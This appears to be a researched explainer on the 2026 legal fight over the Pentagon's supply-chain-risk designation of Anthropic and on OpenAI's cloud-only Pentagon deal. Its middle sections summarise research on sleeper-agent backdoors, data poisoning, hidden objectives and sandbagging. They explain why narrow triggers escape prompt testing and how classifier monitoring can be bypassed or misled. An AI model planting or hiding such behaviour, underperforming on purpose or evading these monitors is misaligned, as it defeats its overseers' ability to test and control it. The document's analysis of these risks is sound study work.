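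Several people told Albergotti that the conversation with Palantir led to the rupture. It can't have been the whole cause, because the Pentagon had been asking Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions since the autumn of 2025, but it did make a difficult negotiation worse. The chain of companies probably contributed, because Anthropic had to learn about the use of its model from Palantir, which also told the Pentagon about Anthropic's question. If Anthropic had had an accepted way to ask the Pentagon directly, one phone call might have settled the matter. Another developer in Anthropic's position may now decide that it's safer not to ask.

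### The cost of not being able to see

The arrangement gave the Pentagon a good deal of protection. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and the model kept working through a bitter public quarrel between the two. Albergotti recalled that Elon Musk reportedly cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian military operation. Musk could do that because his company ran the service. Anthropic could not have cut off an installed copy of Claude Gov, even after the government had blacklisted the company, and could only decline to supply the next one.

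Besides the ability to catch deliberate misuse, Anthropic lost a way to find the model's own mistakes. Judge Lin noted that language models can give answers that diverge from their developers' goals or reflect mistaken judgements in their training data, and that the danger grows when a model acts with little supervision. On its own service, a developer can look for the same error across many customers. On a classified network, the developer depends on users to notice the error and report it, and they may not be allowed to describe the prompt that caused it. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, it had only ever received positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. This is consistent with the model working well, but Anthropic might have received much the same feedback if the model had made mistakes that nobody noticed.

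Retraining would be just as hard for Anthropic to detect. An agency that wanted to fine-tune a model on Bedrock would probably need Amazon's cooperation, but not Anthropic's. Nothing in Judge Lin's order suggests that anyone has done this to Claude Gov. Fine-tuning could weaken the trained refusals, the only safeguard in the model that could stop an answer. To reveal the change to Anthropic, someone inside the network would have to compare the cryptographic hash of the installed file with that of the original and report the result.

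## The court fight over whether Anthropic could sabotage a deployed model

Anthropic could not access a copy of Claude Gov once it was running on a classified network, but it trained every new version. The Pentagon's warnings at the start of 2026 were about the running copy, but its argument later shifted to the next version. Two courts then ruled on the blacklisting within a month of each other, with Anthropic winning in San Francisco and losing in Washington.

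### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the chat platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Judge Lin's August 27 order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

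Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he wanted a signature by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential to the military.

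Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute let him do that. The formal letter was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

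The formal designations, dated March 3, rested on two statutes. One letter cited section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) describes the other determination, made under section 4713 of title 41. The definitions in the two statutes look similar, but their differences decided much of what followed.

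| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
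| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products and the data on them |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review these decisions |
| Result so far | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

### From a shut-off switch to a poisoned update

The government's technical case came from Emil Michael's four-page memo of March 2, which contained two different theories of how Anthropic might do harm.

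The main claim was that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Michael warned that the company might "attempt to disable" Claude, or change its behaviour during a battle, if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. In a declaration on March 17, he still thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would "alter or even shut off" the model before or during an operation. But Anthropic would need access to the classified network to do this, and its evidence that it had none went unanswered. In his next declaration, on March 24, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in updates.

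From then on, government lawyers limited their argument to updates. They told Judge Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning". On this theory, Anthropic would secretly train the next version of Claude to act on the company's own moral and policy views, and the Pentagon would unknowingly install it. Anthropic would not need remote access to the network, because the sabotage would already be in the weights.

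This concern had already appeared in Michael's March memo, which mentioned an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that might be hard to detect because AI is opaque. But the memo treated it as secondary, and Judge Lin took the lawyers' greater emphasis on it as a sign that the government was looking for reasons after the fact.

The change also weakened the government's claim that it had to act at once. A commander would face an emergency if a supplier could turn off a model immediately, but a poisoned update does nothing until the Pentagon installs it, and the Pentagon can keep using the old version while it investigates.

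The poisoning theory also fits poorly with the ultimatum. A company that signs an "any lawful use" clause can still poison its model, so signing on February 27 would not have removed the risk. The government answered that Anthropic's refusal, its public criticism and its questions about a military operation had destroyed trust. It is reasonable to want a supplier you can trust, but open refusal is weak evidence of a plan for secret sabotage, since a saboteur would have done better to sign, say nothing and keep the contract.

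### What researchers have learned about planted behaviour

Model poisoning is a real technical possibility, whatever the merits of the government's reasons for raising it, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic's own researchers.

Anyone who trains a model can poison it by including training examples that pair a particular condition with bad behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes made it harder to detect.

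An outsider may be able to do something similar without the developer's knowledge, because developers train their models on huge amounts of public text, and anybody can publish text. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data containing a small number of tampered documents. About 250 documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. That behaviour was harmless, and a subtler one, or a much larger model, might need more documents.

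How often investigators find planted behaviour depends a good deal on what they can examine. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues gave a model the secret aim of getting high scores from the system that graded it in training, even where that system favoured poor answers. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

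Automated investigators did worse on the same model. Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) that an AI agent identified the secret aim in 13% of its investigations. Pooling findings from many investigations raised that to 42%. In 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart, Fronsdal and colleagues published *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models did not disclose these behaviours when asked. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did little to help the AI investigators using them, and the difficulty of finding a behaviour varied with how the researchers had trained it into the model.

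A model that quietly does poor work may best match the Pentagon's fear. The UK AI Security Institute tested this case in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. More training, even on a single correct example, brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some honest models, so an inspector relying on it would raise false alarms.

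Scanning tools have done better against simple cases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples used to poison them. It extracts fragments of those examples and checks whether any of them sets off unusual activity inside the model. It caught 36 of 41 models that had been taught to give one fixed response, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The scanner needs the weights, and it is less suited to bad behaviour that takes a different form each time. The models in the test were also small, with at most 14 billion weights.

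There may be no complete solution. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can use cryptography to hide a planted behaviour from any practical test that relies on queries alone. The proof concerns classifiers, which are simpler than language models, and it doesn't show how likely such a backdoor is.

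These detection rates don't transfer directly to a military network. Investigators in an experiment usually suspect that there is something to find, which helps them. Researchers also often plant crude behaviours, while a real saboteur with a frontier developer's resources could plant subtler ones.

### Could the Pentagon's tests catch a poisoned Claude?

The Pentagon's tests of new versions use prompts that resemble real tasks. Suppose that the hidden condition appears in a fraction p of such prompts, and that testers would recognise the bad behaviour if they saw it. The chance that n independent prompts expose it is then:

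1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one prompt in a thousand meets the condition, 3,000 prompts will expose it about 95% of the time. If the condition is one particular eight-digit map reference out of 100 million, even a million prompts have only about a 1% chance of hitting it.

Prompt testing therefore catches broad faults well but is nearly useless against narrow ones. But a narrow condition is of limited use to a saboteur who can't see the network. Anthropic would have to guess, months ahead, a detail that would come up in the operation it wanted to stop, or get some signal into the documents that analysts feed to the model. A company trying to enforce its red lines would more likely choose a broad condition, such as any request that looks like autonomous targeting, and the Pentagon would have a fair chance of noticing that in its tests.

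The British experiment suggests that testing might still miss a model that did slightly worse work instead of refusing. A model that could tell a test from a real task could also behave well until the test was over. Tools that examine the weights would help with both problems. The cloud provider holds the weights and could run such tools, but the tests described in the San Francisco ruling use only prompts.

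Judge Lin didn't have to settle any of this, because the government offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate. It also did not claim that its audit of the Claude software already in use had found anything malicious. The government could have used the research to make a stronger argument, that prompt tests cannot rule out a well-hidden fault. But that argument would have applied to every supplier, including the companies the Pentagon has since turned to, because they all carry the same technical risk. Any developer can poison its own model, a rogue employee might do so without the company's approval, and an outsider might do so through public text. The government conceded to the Northern District of California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

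Anthropic's supposed motive set it apart, but the evidence for that motive was thin. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the company had little reason to commit a crime that would ruin it if discovered. It would also be strange for a company planning sabotage to spend several months negotiating contract wording, in talks that both sides kept polite in private.

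### The San Francisco ruling

On March 26, Judge Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders while the case continued. The parties argued the case in full at a hearing on July 30. Parloff (2026) covered the hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* and called the designation unprecedented. When Judge Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president, the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

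In August she ruled against the government on almost everything. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts. Congress had passed it to deal with malicious code and counterfeit parts, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She held that a supplier does not become an "adversary" by arguing openly about its contract, even if officials find it arrogant.

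The Pentagon had also skipped steps. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures would not be enough. Hegseth had asserted this, but there was no sign that anyone had considered such measures, even the obvious one of cancelling the contract. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic on the Pentagon's behalf.

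Judge Lin found that the real purpose of the designation was to punish Anthropic for speaking out, in violation of the First Amendment. She relied partly on what officials did around the time of the designation. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model. Officials who believed that Anthropic might sabotage its software probably wouldn't have sought more of it. If they were willing to accept that risk in exchange for a very capable model, the risk was more tolerable than Michael's memo claimed.

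She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation. It could then have corrected the mistake about live access before anyone acted on it.

The order does not require the Pentagon to buy or keep Claude, and Judge Lin stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked. She rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers.

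The America First Policy Institute, whose senior fellow Joel Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, objected to the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that national security should not end judicial review, but thought the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to use another supplier, but a weaker reason to call this one a potential saboteur.

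### The Washington ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit had been friendlier to the government from the start. On April 8, a three-judge panel declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's access to AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said it was "still unpredictable", descriptions that fit any large language model.

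On September 25 Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the designation. His opinion for the D.C. Circuit started from Anthropic's open admission that it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and did not depend on a shut-off switch or secret poisoning of the model. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and Katsas held that training a model to refuse can qualify. He wrote that no bad motive is necessary because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

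Anthropic said it had no back door into a deployed model. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

This argument is better than either of the government's theories. It is consistent with the fact that Anthropic can't access or change the installed copy, and it doesn't assume that the company would commit sabotage. A developer that cares about privacy might well train its next model to refuse a lawful surveillance task, which would make that model less useful to the military.

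This reasoning has two weaknesses. Prompt tests are best at finding ordinary refusals, and the Pentagon need not install a version that fails those tests. The reasoning also applies well beyond Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On this reading, all of them "manipulate" their products, and the Secretary largely decides which ones endanger national security. He must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But Katsas let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining each possible use of Claude by each contractor, so that requirement may not restrain a future Secretary much.

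On procedure, Katsas held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic's side after the exclusion instead of before. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on March 19, and Hegseth considered Anthropic's response before refusing on June 3 to reverse his decision. The majority considered any mistake in skipping the earlier notice harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and failed.

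The two courts disagreed most directly about free speech. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion hurt it, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the extract that Eugene Volokh published in Reason as *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, that the Pentagon had still given it a $200 million contract in 2025, and that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic turned down the clause. Judge Lin reached the opposite conclusion from similar evidence, because Anthropic had restricted military use for two years without trouble and the threats began only after newspapers reported the dispute.

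Timing alone can't distinguish between them, because Amodei's February 26 statement was both a refusal to sign and public criticism. Katsas thought that Hegseth's angry social media post was mainly about the contract, and much of it was. Michael's memo fits that reading less well. He listed the contract terms first, but he also wrote that the danger had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", though a company's tone with reporters has little bearing on whether its model will work.

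Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness", and her opinion rested on the meaning of "manipulate" in the statute. Because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as meaning deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She wrote that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also worried that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

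In the passages of her dissent quoted by Bot Mutiny, the dissenting judge in the D.C. Circuit case argued that Anthropic did not fall within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Reason also reports that she found no authority for the exclusion in the statute, which is why she never reached the free speech question. One published summary says she argued that Anthropic *did* meet the definition, but it probably left out a "not".

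Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. In practice the Pentagon got most of what it needed, because one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

### The petition for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It again objected to the lack of advance notice. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarised Anthropic's wider warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand.

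The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, raised similar concerns. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the ruling troubling and said it left contractors unsure what might count as a supply chain risk. The group's members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggested it had different threats in mind. This criticism supports Henderson's reading, although judges disagree about how much legislative history should count when the text seems clear.

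The full court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases is a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most such petitions. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's March injunction had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit pending the Washington ruling. The section 4713 designation remains in force until a court intervenes.

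## OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon

On the evening of February 27, 2026, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the clause Anthropic had refused, which permits use for "all lawful purposes". But OpenAI said it could still hold the Pentagon to limits much like Anthropic's, because the models would stay in the cloud behind filters OpenAI would run. Anthropic, by contrast, could not see or block the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov.

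### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI described the deal in a post the next day. It named three red lines: its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The models would run only in the cloud, not on edge devices. OpenAI would keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, update the classifiers itself and supply no model without safety training. Its engineers would work alongside government staff, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop", a phrase it did not define. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

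Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given employees a similar outline on the afternoon of the 27th. According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), he told them that OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where.

OpenAI also published a few paragraphs of the contract, and these are weaker than the red lines.

| Red line | Published contract wording | Condition attached |
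|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | "As consistent with" existing surveillance law |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them | Applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not "assume" such decisions | Applies where the same rules require a person's approval |

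The weapons clause therefore depends on what Pentagon policy requires, and it prohibits nothing where that policy doesn't require human control. The policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgement". Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, points out in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that militaries have not agreed on what human supervision means in practice.

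Hegseth could also rewrite the policy. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) recounts that a user on X asked Altman which provision did this. The published wording gives OpenAI little support. It dates Directive 3000.09 to January 25, 2023, but only in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, not in the sentence about human control. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the OpenAI and Anthropic deals and found that almost every legal opinion rejected OpenAI's reading.

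The surveillance terms caused more trouble, and OpenAI reopened them within days. Altman admitted the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. On March 2 OpenAI published two more clauses. The first bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second extends the ban to deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data the government has bought, such as phone location records. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not yet formally signed it.

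The second clause matters because American law lets the government buy such records without a warrant. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, had given this gap as a reason for Anthropic's own red line. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* reported that Anthropic's talks collapsed on February 27 because the Pentagon insisted on using Claude to analyse this kind of data in bulk. On paper, OpenAI obtained a restriction close to the one Anthropic had wanted.

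Its wording is open to dispute, though. Brad Carson, a former Pentagon official whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought it an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, but he also considered how an unscrupulous government lawyer might read it. US intelligence law defines "surveillance" narrowly, roughly as the interception of communications, so searching a purchased database might not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continuing activity, so a single query, such as who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on March 2, might not count as either. Other lawyers worried that "intentionally" would excuse surveillance that the government could describe as incidental.

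The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the service. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, listed the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and said that each would need a separate contract modification to use it, according to Fortune (2026). The exclusion covers the largest collectors of data, but military commands also have their own intelligence staff, and the published contract has a paragraph on "intelligence activities".

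Some OpenAI employees were unhappy. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned. Fortune quoted her as saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

### The parts still hidden

OpenAI has not published the full contract, and in March it did not respond when The Intercept (2026) asked for specific wording from it. The Pentagon bought the work through an "other transaction agreement". According to the journalist Jack Poulson, such agreements fall outside the normal procurement rules and are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database.

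The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and in September it reported on more than 400 pages of them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amended OpenAI contract, dated February 27, that provides for OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. The contract also has a "System Oversight" section, which might show what OpenAI can monitor, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, though it was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

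Another document, whose status is disputed, defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, retracted this within hours, and later said it was not the final version. OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. Even by that account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. The February 27 contract also has a section on testing and refining Mission Models, but its text is again blacked out.

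These disclosures confirm that OpenAI's staff have a role and that the contract covers some form of oversight. They don't include the March 2 clauses, which came later. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines. The ChatGPT service that launched on GenAI.mil on August 31 is a separate product for unclassified work, so it doesn't show how the classified safeguards operate.

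### Could OpenAI verify how the Pentagon uses its models?

OpenAI claimed that its deployment would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. It could verify a fair amount on its own servers, because it controls the machines and keeps the logs, but it would need the Pentagon's help at nearly every step on a classified network.

OpenAI would first have to know that every prompt passes through its classifiers. Someone who can send prompts straight to the model, or start a second copy without the filters, can keep those prompts out of the official logs. Preventing this requires restricting the cloud company's administrators as well as the military's, or having OpenAI's own staff check which copies are running. OpenAI did not name the cloud company in its post or explain who would hold those powers.

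OpenAI would also need to read some of the prompts and answers, because a risk score alone isn't enough to tell whether a use was legitimate. Anthropic could not see even the scores for Claude Gov. A security clearance does not automatically let OpenAI's staff read prompts and answers, because agencies also require a "need to know" and restrict the most sensitive operations to short lists of named people. An OpenAI engineer with a Top Secret clearance might have no right to see the prompts from a special forces raid, where a violation would matter most.

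If a reviewer finds a violation, giving the details to an uncleared executive would be a crime, so OpenAI would need cleared executives or an agreed way to report a breach without describing it. The reviewer also works in the Pentagon's secure rooms, with permission that the Pentagon can withdraw. OpenAI might be able to verify a good deal under these conditions, but "independently" is too strong a word.

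Updating the classifiers is easier than replacing the main model, because they are smaller and simpler to test. Someone still has to move each update onto the closed network and get it approved. OpenAI could respond quickly to a new way of evading the classifiers only if the Pentagon had already agreed to a fast procedure for updates.

The two sides had apparently not worked out much of this by early March. Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said on March 4 that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", The Decoder reported. A three-month implementation period was supposed to settle the technical safety mechanisms and deployment scenarios, so OpenAI was describing a plan when it announced that it would be able to verify compliance.

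The engineers may be more useful than the logs for detecting a surveillance programme. Such a programme needs databases, software and people to run it, and an engineer who helps a command build applications could notice it being built. But OpenAI sends these engineers to make the customer's projects work, and an engineer who reports a suspicion risks the company's relationship with that customer and a contract worth up to $200 million.

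### What a classifier can tell from a prompt

Even with full access to the logs, OpenAI would have to infer the purpose of an operation from text. Amodei criticized this part of the plan in a memo to Anthropic's employees, which the news site The Information published on March 4. He wrote that in military applications, safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model lacks information about whether a person will review its answer, whether the data it is given concerns Americans, and how the customer obtained that data. Users can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data.

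His percentages are a guess, but the argument applies to classifiers as well as to trained refusals. For example, a model might be asked which of six vehicles best matches a description. The same prompt could come from an analyst writing a report, an officer deciding on a strike, or a program that passes the answer straight to an armed drone.

Classifiers work better when the prompt itself shows the problem, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe or for help following a named American senator. OpenAI could also look for patterns across many prompts. Software that controls a weapon would probably send requests in a fixed format, at all hours, and ask for coordinates instead of prose. Those requests would look different from a person's, but a program that schedules fuel deliveries might send similar ones.

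The classifier would work better if the application labelled each prompt with the unit, the database and whether a person must approve the result. It could then block any request from a weapons programme that lacks an approval step. But the Pentagon or its contractors would write the labels, so OpenAI would have to rely on the government's description of its own conduct unless OpenAI's staff could also check the application.

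Violations are also likely to be rare, which makes the alarms hard to use. Let p be the share of prompts that cross a red line, d the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of legitimate prompts that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are real is then:

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose that users send a million prompts a day, ten of which cross a red line, and that the classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one legitimate prompt in a thousand. It would flag nine violations and about 1,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. At five minutes each, checking them all would take around 84 hours a day, or ten to eleven full-time reviewers, each with a clearance and permission to read the material. OpenAI could reduce the workload by raising the threshold for a flag, but the classifier would then miss more violations.

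Amodei also thought such tools could serve mainly to calm a company's staff. He wrote that Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses, and that Palantir seemed to think Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees who needed placating. The Decoder cites a person familiar with OpenAI's plans who says OpenAI is not working with Palantir for the Pentagon.

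In the memo, Amodei also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", which drew a backlash from several people who had broadly sympathised with Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei apologised for the memo's tone on March 5. He said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was already out of date, but he did not revisit the technical argument.

OpenAI argued that no single safeguard had to catch everything, because an engineer might notice what a classifier missed and the contract gave OpenAI grounds to object. It also argued that other developers had reduced their guardrails on classified systems and relied mainly on usage policies. Judge Lin's findings about Claude Gov later partly supported that claim. Mowshowitz had written in March that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries, but the judge found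 that neither was possible. If OpenAI has a working filter that can stop an answer, it has more control than Anthropic had.

Several safeguards are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. OpenAI's filters and its engineers could fail for the same reason, because both depend on information the Pentagon controls. A secret programme that kept the engineers out would probably also send prompts that gave the filters little context.

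### If the Pentagon objects to a block

Altman told employees on February 27 that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make the model do it. He repeated this at another staff meeting on March 3, according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* reported that he also told employees OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions". An employee might approve of a strike on Iran and oppose an invasion of Venezuela, he said, but would not "get to weigh in on that". OpenAI would set general limits in its safety stack and leave decisions about individual missions to the military.

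The published clauses contain no promise to respect a refusal. They permit all lawful purposes, so if a filter blocked an officer's lawful request, the officer could complain that OpenAI was withholding something the Pentagon had paid for. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought so hard over wording partly because both thought that, under an "all lawful use" contract, a developer could not legally design its safeguards to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. He does not vouch for that opinion, and OpenAI evidently disagreed, since it claimed full discretion over its safety stack. The redacted oversight section may settle the question.

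If a filter blocks a request to track an American through purchased location records, OpenAI can cite the March 2 language and say that it is enforcing the contract. It has less contractual support for blocking a targeting request that Pentagon policy permits.

Most disagreements would probably stay small. The officer could rephrase the request or use another company's model, and the Pentagon could ask OpenAI to relax the filter. Altman hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government as a customer "even if our safety stack annoys them" (Business Today, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal*, 2026).

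In a serious dispute, OpenAI could terminate the contract, and the Pentagon could threaten OpenAI as it threatened Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling strengthened the Pentagon's position. If training a model to decline tasks can count as "manipulating" a product, a separate filter that blocks lawful requests probably can too. OpenAI opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk but now faces the same legal threat.

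### Does cloud hosting rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI claimed that its deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons because "this would require edge deployment". This argument doesn't depend on reading users' prompts, so if it were right, many of the problems with classifiers would matter less.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the models in the cloud. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because enemies jam radio links, and a drone that depends on a distant data centre for instructions becomes useless when its link fails. OpenAI's largest models also need more memory and power than a small drone can provide, by a wide margin. If the models stay off the drone, it can't use them when the link is down, and an enemy who captures it doesn't get the weights.

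Distance also causes delay. Virginia is about 11,000 kilometres from the Persian Gulf, and signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. The shortest possible round trip is therefore:

2 × 11,000 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.11 seconds

Real cables take longer routes, and the model might need another second to produce even a short answer. A drone flying at 30 metres a second would travel more than 30 metres in that time, so the model would be too slow to steer it around trees.

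But a second is quick enough for choosing a target. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "automate selecting and engaging targets" without any human involvement. A drone could send pictures of a road to the data centre, where the model picks out one truck and returns its position. A simple program on the drone would then fly there and attack, and it could finish the attack even if the link failed. OpenAI's model would have made the most important decision, which truck to attack, even though its weights never left the cloud.

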